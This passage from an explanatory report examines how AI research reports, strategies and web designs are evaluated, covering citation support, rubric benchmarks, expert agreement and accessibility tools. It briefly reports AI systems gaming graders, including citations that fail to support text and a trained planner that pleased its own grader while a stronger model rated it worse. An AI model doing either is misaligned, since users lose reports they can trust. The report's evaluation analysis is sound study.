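A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages could easily trust a report in which half the citations don't support the text. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the text fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The shares of links that worked and of cited pages that were on topic both stayed above 92%.

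The figures in the last column may be too low. The software assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any the writer didn't mean it to cover. It also tested each citation separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two sources could fail both tests. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the grader's judgements by hand. Even so, the gap between relevance and support is large enough to matter.

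### Did the writer find the studies that matter?

The text of a review doesn't show whether a trial is missing. Search recall, the share of all relevant studies that a search finds, is hard to measure because nobody knows how many relevant studies exist. It is largely unrelated to citation recall, which concerns only sentences already in the review.

Researchers face this problem in systematic reviews, which aim to find every study that meets stated conditions. They can estimate a search's recall by collecting some relevant studies in other ways, such as asking specialists or reading the reference lists of earlier reviews, and counting how many of those studies the search finds. If it finds nine out of ten, its estimated recall is 90%.

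A second, independent search can also supply the comparison. Suppose a search of journal databases finds 12 trials of the blood-pressure drug. A separate search of a register, where researchers record trials before running them, finds 8, of which 7 are among the 12. The database search therefore found 7 of the 8 trials in the register, which gives an estimated recall of 88%. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of trials that the two searches found and $m$ is the number that both found, the estimated total is

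$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 8}{7} \approx 13.7$$

Together, the two searches found 13 different trials, so perhaps one more is missing. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and a 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 47% to almost 100%.

The calculation assumes that a trial found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. If both searches tend to miss the same trials, such as unpublished ones, the estimated recall will be too high. A second search that repeated the first would find the same 12 trials and give an estimate of 100%, however many trials both had missed. A developer who checks one research agent's search with another agent that uses the same search engine may overestimate recall for this reason.

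In this example, only the register search found the trial that reported kidney damage. The original review includes 12 of the 13 known trials, a recall of 92%, but omits the one the pharmacist most needs.

When the total number of relevant studies is unknown, a benchmark can treat the reference list of a published survey (a review article) as the complete list. *DRBench Pro* (2026) describes recall against such a list as a standard measure for survey-style reports. This makes automatic scoring easy, but a report gets no credit for finding a relevant study missing from that list.

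### How well do benchmarks grade research reports?

ResearchRubrics, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, contains 101 requests for research reports on subjects from history to business planning. People wrote all 2,593 grading criteria, and two others reviewed each set. The paper calls them experts, meaning they had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, not that they specialized in each subject. Criteria have weights from −5 to +5, and a language model grades each as fully met, partly met or not met. Gemini's agent, the best of three agents from 2025, scored 67.7%, or 61.5% without credit for partly met criteria.

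Nearly half of the failures involved leaving out points that the request didn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect, or not connecting information from different sources. For instance, a review of a treatment might leave out its side effects because nobody explicitly asked for them.

On yes-or-no verdicts, the grading models' agreement with nine human annotators was 0.72 to 0.76 (macro F1), similar to the figure for HealthBench. Agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partly" was added as a third option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, although some of the drop is expected because three options are harder to guess correctly than two. They also had a language model rewrite the criteria in more detail, and agreement on yes-or-no verdicts fell to between 0.51 and 0.56.

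*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark for which language models wrote the criteria. The researchers started with about 54,000 survey articles and had GPT-4.1 mini turn sections of them into 21,400 questions and 160,000 rubric items covering 75 fields. An item might test whether an answer cites a particular study or mentions a limitation of a method. Thirty-one specialists, nearly all doctoral students, assessed a sample and judged that 87% of its items deserved at least a sentence in an answer.

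Perplexity's research agent did best of 18 systems, covering 75.3% of the rubric content in answers of about 250 words. Longer answers score higher on these rubrics, as they do on others. Without the word limit, the agent's answers averaged 1,431 words, and its coverage on a smaller set of questions rose from 76.2% to 85.3%.

Yifei and colleagues also asked the specialists which of two answers was better. Specialists agreed with one another 84% of the time. A language-model judge agreed with them 71% of the time without a rubric and 74% with rubric scores added, still 10 points below the specialists' agreement with one another. The model also rated items as completely covered more often than the specialists did, 26.0% of the time compared with 12.3%.

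Judges can still make mistakes when they have a reference answer. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) has 1,618 questions from an online forum and Chinese exams, each with a reference answer checked by specialists. Judges compare two paragraph-length answers with the reference and choose the better one or declare a tie. Across 7,323 comparisons, people chose correctly 79.9% of the time and GPT-5 62.5%. Always choosing the longer answer was right 47.7% of the time. Models were especially bad at recognising ties. Of the seven models tested on this, the best identified only 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. The answers are much shorter than a literature review. The researchers also deliberately chose pairs that were close in quality, so judges might do better on reviews that clearly differ in quality.

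Among the 2026 benchmarks, ScholarQA-CS2 comes closest to testing a literature review. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes how it scores reports from ten systems on four measures: citation precision, citation recall, coverage of expected content, and relevance to the question. An initial reading of the reports suggested that research agents went off topic more often than they made things up, which citation scores alone wouldn't show. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) says that the 9,430 criteria in another 2026 benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II, come from investigative articles by experts, and that experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. Those criteria also cover analysis, while the four ScholarQA-CS2 measures don't show whether a report drew the right conclusion from its sources.

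### Does a survey-based rubric reward repeating the survey?

Suppose a 2021 survey concluded that a blood-pressure drug doesn't harm the kidneys, but a large trial in 2024 found that it does. A rubric based on the survey might include the item "says that the drug is safe for the kidneys". An up-to-date review would lose that point for correctly reporting the harm. Sharma and colleagues similarly fault ReportBench, a benchmark that measures overlap with published surveys, for "prioritizing replication".

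Yifei and colleagues tested whether systems gained from finding the survey behind a question by searching each answer's references for the survey's title. Of the 13 systems that sometimes cited the source survey, eight had higher average coverage in the answers that cited it and five had lower. The overall gain was only about 1.1 percentage points. This gives some reassurance against copying, but the test compares answers to different questions. It also can't detect a survey that a system read without citing or saw during training.

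Systems were instructed to use only sources published before the survey, but about 30% of citations broke that rule. Breaking it changed average coverage by at most about 1.3 points. Citing newer sources therefore doesn't usually lower a system's score, although an average over thousands of questions could easily hide the few where a later study overturned the survey's conclusion.

Another reply is that the rubrics aren't drawn entirely from surveys, since about 39% of ResearchQA's items come from GPT-4.1 mini's training instead. These items broaden the rubrics, but the specialists found that they were more often empty, unclear or wrong. Yifei and colleagues also removed questions on which they expected experts to give very different answers. This makes the remaining rubrics fairer but leaves out disputed questions, where repeating a survey would do the most harm.

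None of these replies deals with a report that contradicts the survey for good reason. Sharma and colleagues had people write criteria from scratch, which avoids dependence on a single survey but still depends on what the writers know. A published survey at least has specialist authors and peer reviewers. *FS-Researcher* describes a setup for DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark, in which the grader compares each report with one written by Gemini's research agent, so a report may score higher for resembling another AI's work. A survey-based rubric is a reasonable partial check of established knowledge. A low score suggests that a report has missed much of that knowledge, but the rubric does little to test whether the report is current or its conclusions are sound.

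### Weighing the evidence

Suppose the writer corrects the pharmacist's review to include all 13 trials, and it now says, "Twelve of thirteen trials found no kidney damage." Every trial exists, the citations support the sentence, and no trial is missing. But suppose the drug damages the kidneys of one patient in 200. If the twelve smaller trials each gave the drug to 60 people, each had about a 74% chance of seeing no cases. The thirteenth gave it to 4,000 people, among whom we would expect about 20 cases. The twelve trials are weak evidence of safety, and the review is dangerously misleading because it counts every trial equally.

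A program could extract the number of patients in each trial and flag this mistake. It could also check whether the review mentions each trial's size and design. But the right weight for a trial also depends on how researchers chose the patients, how many dropped out, whether the measurements were suitable, and whether the people studied resemble the pharmacist's patients. How much each factor matters varies with the question, and experts can disagree about it, as they do in peer review. A rubric can check for a specific limitation that its writer already knows about. Even the best system in ResearchQA fully covered only about 48% of the rubric items that described limitations.

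Some studies deserve no weight, such as the fraudulent articles that businesses called paper mills produce for sale. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* examined 299 systematic reviews in the life sciences and found that 17 cited such articles three or more times. One of the 17 cited 13 that journals had already retracted. Another of the 17 reviews was cited in a US federal rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. A program can compare a review's references with a list of retracted articles, but a fraudulent study that nobody has exposed will pass a check that the cited paper exists, and it may fully support the sentence that cites it.

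## What can be checked in a strategy before it is tried?

A strategy recommends an action whose results lie in the future, unlike a literature review, which describes existing research. Suppose a company that makes electric kettles asks a model whether to start selling in a neighbouring country, and the model writes a memo recommending a launch through supermarkets. The company can check some parts of the memo immediately and others only after years, and it may never be able to check the most important claim.

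| What the memo contains | How to check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, a warehouse and staff will cost £1.4 million | Add up the separate costs | Now |
| The launch fits the board's limit of £1.5 million | Compare the two figures | Now |
| People there buy 2 million kettles a year | Look up the cited trade report | Now |
| The kettles meet the country's safety rules | Compare the design with the regulations | Now |
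| The company will sell 100,000 kettles in 2028 | Count the sales | January 2029 |
| The launch will earn more than licensing the design to a local manufacturer | No direct check, because the company will do only one of them | Possibly never |

### What the company can check now

A program can check a strategy's arithmetic, and it can check the market size the same way it would check a citation in a literature review. Legal limits are harder to check because someone has to know which rules apply, but a lawyer can usually work that out before the launch.

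The company can also check whether the memo's figures agree with one another. The memo forecasts revenue of £3 million from selling 100,000 kettles at £30 each. The multiplication is correct, but according to a later page, supermarkets keep £10 of the price of each kettle, so the company would receive only £2 million.

A language-model judge can also check whether the memo considers alternatives, such as licensing the design or staying out of the country. This catches a memo with only one option, but a writer can pass the check by adding a weak alternative and dismissing it in a sentence.

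Even if the model corrects the revenue and the memo passes every check, the recommendation still depends on the assumption that the company will win 5% of the market. If each kettle costs £12 to make and deliver, the company earns £8 on each, and the 100,000 sales a year expected at that share repay the £1.4 million in under two years. With 2% of the market, repayment takes more than four years. A program can repeat this calculation for any share, which shows the board how much the repayment time depends on the assumption, but it can't show which share to expect.

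### Forecasts with a date

Before a strategy is tried, a judge can check whether the memo's forecasts are precise enough to score later. A company can score a sales forecast in 2029 if it gives a number for that year, but it can't score a promise of "strong early growth", which has no number or date.

Adding a probability makes a forecast more informative. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

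$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the memo gives a 70% chance of selling at least 100,000 kettles, it scores 0.09 if the company does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they actually believe rather than exaggerating their confidence.

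The score on a single forecast depends heavily on luck, so a memo should contain many forecasts. Some can be about early events, such as whether two supermarket chains will have agreed to stock the kettles by June. But a recession could make most of the forecasts fail together, and managers could reach the sales figure by selling kettles below cost. Accurate forecasts also wouldn't show that launching was better than licensing.

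Later results can also be a poor measure of quality. *TastyBench* (2025), which tests whether models can predict which research will prove useful, ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. This measure needs no experts, and *TastyBench* describes it as a decent guide to how much a paper helped its field, but also notes that it favours practical improvements many other researchers can use. A careful study of a neglected question could therefore rank low.

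### Why one outcome proves little

Suppose a supermarket launch succeeds 60% of the time and an online launch 40% of the time. If two similar companies try one strategy each, there is a 48% chance that both succeed or both fail, in which case the results don't show which strategy is better. There is a 36% chance that only the supermarket launch succeeds and a 16% chance that only the online launch does. So when only one launch succeeds, it is the one with the worse strategy about three times in ten.

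The number of trials needed to tell the strategies apart depends on how much error is acceptable. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, the number of trials of each strategy is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This comes to about 95 trials of each strategy if their success rates are 60% and 40%, and about 390 if they are 55% and 45%, but the company will enter the country only once.

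The company can still run trials of smaller decisions. For example, it could sell the kettle at £30 in a random half of 190 shops and at £25 in the rest, then compare the results. That would help it set the price but wouldn't show whether it should have entered the country.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Because outcomes are slow and noisy, people usually judge a plan by asking experts to read and rate it. Testing how well these ratings predict results requires carrying out dozens of plans, including ones the experts rated poorly.

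*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' scores for research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. The ideas were about prompting language models, and 19 came from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had scored them in an earlier study. The ideas were then assigned at random to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Finally, 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

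| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but ended up lower on all of them. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, though the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance.

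Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the methods would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether they had. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with existing methods. Some AI ideas were too ambitious for the time and money available. In six projects, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned human one, though leaving out those six didn't change the main result.

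On most measures, an idea's score before it was tried correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Some of this must be noise, since reviewers often disagree and one person's attempt is a single trial of an idea. The researchers also had to keep the core method as written, whereas in ordinary work they could have changed it when it failed. But noise alone wouldn't make the scores of the AI's ideas fall further on average. The first reviewers seem to have systematically overrated those ideas, and more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't have corrected that. The study covers only one narrow type of research, and the model is now old.

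### Scoring research plans with a rubric

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans without carrying any of them out. Language models extracted a research goal from each of thousands of published papers, along with a rubric listing ten features of a good plan. Qwen3-30B, the model being trained, was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. An unchanged copy of the same model graded the plan using the rubric. A plan satisfied a rubric item only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost.

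Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training. They covered 100 goals, with three experts for each.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
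| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

All three experts agreed on 33 goals, preferring the trained model's plan for 31 and the original's for 2. If each expert had independently preferred the trained plan 70% of the time, we would expect them to agree on the trained plan for about 34 goals and the original for about 3. Their judgments therefore support the claim that training improved the plans on average, but show little sign of agreement about which particular plans were better.

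The lower scores for clarity and feasibility suggest that the model learned to write more elaborate plans. During training, the scores the grader gave for cost and effort improved, while those a stronger model gave got worse.

Experts considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. The rest may have been included partly because each rubric comes from a single paper. In the rubric for improving the documentation that language models read before using software tools, for example, one item requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn, so a plan that achieved the goal in another way would lose the point.

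Goel and colleagues used a jury of three stronger language models instead of experts to judge the medical research plans. On the machine-learning plans, the jury's majority verdict matched the experts' with a kappa of only 0.297. The 73.4% figure for better results is also a prediction. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers' predictions of this kind were too generous to the AI ideas.

### Can models predict which proposal researchers prefer?

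*TASTE* tests whether models share experts' judgement of research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) developed the test through the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic.

The researchers started with 93 proposals by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. They settled on 45 questions, including some they wrote themselves, and used the same model to generate three new proposals for each, 135 in total. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The judges then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

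The first round allowed 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
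|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, reflects both discussion and a filter that kept only strongly confident judgements. Without the filter, discussion didn't raise agreement. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, but each figure comes from only about 60 to 75 comparisons, so the gain could easily be chance. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, which is some evidence that discussion did more than cancel out noise.

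The final benchmark uses only strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to 10 appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with 77% of the labels. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took a score for each from the opposing discussion pair and compared the two, even though the scores could come from different people. Agreement was 83% when they used only cases where one other researcher had scored both proposals, but they could do this for just 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% also depends on which pairs they dropped to meet the limit of 10. When they dropped pairs at random, the estimate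 ranged from 70% to 82%.

When asked to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher preferred, the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 scored 58%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average, so the ranking is weak evidence that any of them has good judgement. The ranking is also unstable, since Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when asked for its own judgement instead of the researcher's.

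Other results are better evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But it scored only 31% on the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question.

The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to judge how well a proposal answered its question. Even so, 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs relied mainly on this criterion, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised five models' average accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three of the 18 pairs per model. In ordinary use, preferring proposals that answer the question would often be sensible, so the models' errors may reflect a failure to follow instructions more than a lack of judgement.

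The order of the proposals mattered too. Swapping them changed the probability a model gave to its preferred proposal by an average of up to 25 points, depending on the model. The benchmark averages over both orders, but models more sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

Models may also be able to make relevant judgments that their choices between proposals don't reflect. When asked separately which proposal in a pair was more novel, five leading models gave answers that correlated with the experts' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51 but had little connection with the models' own choices.

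### What the filter leaves out

Filtering makes sense for a benchmark because a label that other experts reject about half the time can't show whether a model is right. But after discussion, experts were strongly confident in their judgments on only about a fifth of the comparisons, and the benchmark leaves out the rest. It also leaves out close calls, which are common when an organisation chooses between several reasonable plans.

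A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In 23%, researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty. The company's board could disagree about the kettle launch for the same reasons. A test that selects questions people agree on is likely to contain fewer questions that raise such disagreements.

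The labels also come from few people. Of the ten researchers, one supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' sampled scores contradicted the label. Fable 5 matched 56% of those labels and 64% of the 63 that the other researchers supported, so disputed labels explain only part of its low score.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so a score of 100% would only mean that a model could predict which proposals these researchers confidently preferred. The researchers may have been wrong about which would succeed.

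### Blind comparisons of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that OpenAI recommended after finding faults in its coding tests, applies expert comparison to a much wider range of work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including legal work, nursing, engineering and sales. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience. A task might require a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a revenue forecast. On average, a professional takes about seven hours to complete one.

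Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. Experts could sometimes guess the source because some models' work had recognisable patterns and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its output.

In the results published in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. It did particularly well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Scores for OpenAI's models had been rising steadily, so newer models probably score higher.

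Presentation affects the verdicts. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, and took the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by about 5 percentage points. Much of that may be a real improvement, because unreadable pages make a report worse, but a neater layout wouldn't make the kettle company's market share any more plausible.

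OpenAI also built an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These figures give half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automatic grader agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which may reflect a preference for its own style. The 66% figure leaves out 12 tasks that the grader couldn't assess reliably, such as some that needed internet access or software it couldn't run. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts.

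A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work was, because it counts a dangerously wrong report as one loss, the same as a report slightly less detailed than the professional's. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of ratings they considered GPT-5's work better. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, roughly 3% of all ratings, were for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

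## What can be checked in a design?

A company can try out a web page as soon as it is finished, while the results of a strategy take years. Suppose a dental clinic asks a model to design a page where patients book appointments. The brief requires a calendar of free times, a form for the patient's name and phone number, and a confirmation message after each booking. The page can fail in at least six ways, and programs can check for some of them much better than others.

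| Question | What a program can check | Where automation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Does it load? | The page opens without errors | It may be the wrong page for the clinic |
| Do the buttons and forms work? | Pressing "Book" saves the appointment | The brief may leave out something patients need, such as a way to cancel |
| Can people with disabilities use it? | Text stands out from its background and every field has a label | A label may make no sense |
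| Does it fit a small screen? | Nothing overlaps or runs off the edge | The calendar may be hard to find below several photographs |
| Can people complete their task? | An AI agent can make a booking | Patients may still get lost |
| Do people like it? | A model can predict designers' scores | Patients may have different tastes |

### Turning the brief into tests

A program can open the page, choose a time, fill in the form, press the button and check that the new appointment appears in the clinic's records. But someone has to write such a test for every function. A test that looks for a button labelled "Book" would also reject a working page whose button is labelled "Confirm".

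*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work for small web applications. A language model first fills gaps in the brief with simple, testable choices, such as the length of an appointment. The model being trained sees this expanded brief, so the grader doesn't mark it on hidden requirements. The language model then lists the requirements, splits them until each can fail separately, and removes duplicates and anything the brief doesn't support. Some requirements apply when the page loads and others after the user does something. For the clinic, the list might include these four requirements, shown with the paper's penalties for missing features of each type.

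| When | Requirement | Type | Penalty if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On loading | The calendar shows free times | main function | 0.35 |
| After choosing a time | The patient can enter a name and number | main function | 0.35 |
| After booking | Nobody else can book the same time | rule | 0.25 |
| After booking | A confirmation message appears | visible result | 0.15 |

A page with serious coding errors scores 0, and one that can't run scores 0.1. Any other page scores

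$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the sum of the penalties, capped just below 1. A page that lets two patients book the same time but is otherwise perfect would score 0.80, although the clinic couldn't use it.

The grader, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and works out what each click would do, much as the grader in *Agentic Rubrics* graded patches without running them. It never uses a browser, so it could easily miss that a cookie notice covers a button on a phone.

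Jin and colleagues used these scores to further train Ling-3.0-Flash, a model already trained on example applications. They then tested it on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive web applications.

| Training | Pass rate on MiniAppBench |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 26.85% |
| Plus a reward only when every requirement is met | 27.00% |
| Plus the graded score | 33.00% |
| Plus the graded score and extra weight on the code behind each fault | 41.25% |

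The all-or-nothing reward barely helped, probably because nearly every attempt at a hard brief misses something and so gets the same score of zero. The benchmark has its own scoring procedure, so the gains don't come only from learning what the training grader rewards. The pass rate rose in five of the six subject areas but fell from 31.6% to 24.1% in the sixth, tools. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the applications.

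### Contrast and labels

Accessibility means that people with disabilities can use a page, including those who rely on a keyboard or on a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. The international standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a list of requirements called success criteria. One of them sets a minimum contrast between text and background. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-Bench*, give the formula as

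$$C = \frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

where $C$ is the contrast, $L_1$ is the brightness of the text or the background, whichever is lighter, and $L_2$ is the brightness of the other, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary text needs a contrast of at least 4.5, and large text at least 3. On a white background, a grey with a brightness of 0.184 has a contrast of 4.48 and fails. The next darker grey on an ordinary screen, at 0.181, has a contrast of 4.54 and passes, though hardly anyone could tell the two apart.

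Checking colour contrast takes little effort, and many pages need it. The UK Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) reports contrast failures on 77.3% of the websites in its simplified audits. But the contrast formula needs a single background colour. *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) describes automatic tests that found over 1,000 problems on about 300 pages with no false alarms, though they missed problems with text over an image or a gradient.

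Checking for labels has a more basic limit. A program can detect that the phone-number field has no label for a screen reader to announce. But if the designer labels it "Field 3", the check passes and a blind patient still won't know what to enter.

### What share of barriers do automatic tools find?

Several studies have measured how much automatic accessibility tools miss. A team from the Government Digital Service built a page with 143 deliberate barriers and ran ten tools on it (*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage*, 2017). Mishra, Karthik and colleagues tested axe-core, a widely used free tool, against problems that experts had reported on 24 pages of scholarly websites (*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, 2026). Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues collected 682 small test cases for ten criteria that often need human checking, then searched for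 the best combination of rules from 11 tools (*InterA11y*, 2026).

Zhong and colleagues instead cite an analysis of how many WCAG criteria the common tools cover at all. *ScreenAudit* (2025) cites research on the types of problem that blind and partially sighted people encountered on mobile websites and apps.

| What the study counted | Tools | Share found or covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted barriers | best single tool | 37% | *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* |
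| Planted barriers | all ten together | 71% | same |
| Problems in expert audits | axe-core | 36% | Mishra and colleagues |
| Faulty test cases, hard criteria | best combination of rules | 33.5% | Zhong and colleagues |
| WCAG criteria | widely used tools together | about 17% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Types of problem users met | current mobile tools | 10% (4 of 40) | *ScreenAudit* |

The Government Digital Service also gives a figure of 30% to 40%, but only as something people believe. *Flow-A11y* (2026) cites independent estimates of 30% to 57% for real-world failures.

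Tools cover a smaller share of the rules than of the faults, mainly because some rules are broken far more often than others. In the simplified UK audits, the five most commonly broken criteria accounted for 55% of the problems. WCAG 2.1 has 50 criteria at the two levels those audits cover, so a tool that detected every breach of those five would cover 10% of the rules and 55% of the faults. The share of rules can also overstate what a tool detects, since a tool may count as covering image descriptions when it detects missing ones but not wrong ones.

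The share of faults a tool finds also depends on whether repeated faults count separately. Suppose the clinic's page has 40 pale labels and a calendar that keyboard users can enter but not leave, so they cannot book. A tool that detects only low contrast misses the calendar fault but still finds 40 of the 41 faults, or 98%. The Government Digital Service counts repeated failures on a page as one problem, and by that method the tool finds one of two.

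The choice of test cases also affects the result. Zhong and colleagues deliberately chose criteria that automatic tools handle badly, so 33.5% is probably too low for ordinary pages. The 71% may be too high. A commenter on the 2017 test pointed out that the page had no complex components, such as date pickers, which tools handle poorly, and the clinic's calendar is one of these.

How much a developer can trust a reported fault depends on the tool. In Mishra and colleagues' study, about 90% of axe-core's findings matched the experts' reports, and in Zhong and colleagues' tests it raised no false alarms. But across all 11 tools in those tests, an average of 36% of each tool's findings were false alarms.

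### Agents that operate the page

Many barriers appear only when someone uses the page. Mishra and colleagues gave AI agents a browser and separate instructions for each criterion, so an agent could press the Tab key repeatedly and see whether it got stuck. The agents found 67 of the 78 reported problems, including nine of ten keyboard problems that both axe-core and a model without a browser had missed.

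Only 56% of their findings matched the experts' reports. That implies about 120 findings, of which about 53 were not in the reports, compared with about three for axe-core. Some of the 53 may be real faults, because an audit report may not list every one. A developer would still have to investigate them all.

Zhong and colleagues got better results by having ordinary programs take the measurements and a language model interpret them using a rubric. On 197 cases from real pages, their system found 79.0% of the faults, and 93.1% of its findings were correct. The strongest earlier system based on a language model found 44.4% of the faults. The test covered only the ten WCAG criteria the system was built for, so its performance on the others is unknown.

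Even a perfect WCAG checker would miss some barriers. *TaskAudit* (2025) cites a study in which an earlier version of the guidelines covered only 32% of the problems that disabled users experienced. In a later study, the guidelines covered 22 of 36 problem types (61%). The higher figure doesn't show that the guidelines improved, because it is a share of problem types rather than of individual problems.

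### Can patients make a booking?

Most people will probably open the clinic's page on a phone. A program can narrow the browser window and detect text that overlaps or disappears. The UK auditors check this by hand, enlarging each page to 400% and simulating a small screen, and they found failures on 55.4% of sites. Neither check is likely to flag a page where the calendar fits the screen but sits below six photographs of the dentists.

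An AI agent can try to book an appointment, and if it succeeds, a booking is possible. But the agent may find the calendar by reading the page's code, which patients don't see. It also doesn't have shaky hands or give up after a minute, as some patients do. *Beyond Checklist Compliance* (2026) cites studies from Argentina and Poland in which users' assessments revealed barriers that technical measures hadn't fully captured.

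The clinic could watch some patients try to use the page. If one patient in five can't get past a confusing button, the chance that all five testers get past it is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, so a small test can miss a common problem. With 15 testers, the chance falls to about 4%. The testers also need to resemble the clinic's patients, because five young office workers may have no trouble with a page that older patients can't use.

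### Do people like how it looks?

Some rules of visual design are easy to program. The guidelines that Deng and colleagues wrote with three senior designers require gaps of 4, 12 or a multiple of 8 pixels, and a page that is roughly 60% main colour, 30% secondary colour and 10% accent colour. These are rules of thumb, like the bus summary's rule about numbers. A 14-pixel gap breaks the spacing rule, but patients are unlikely to notice it, and an ugly page can follow both rules.

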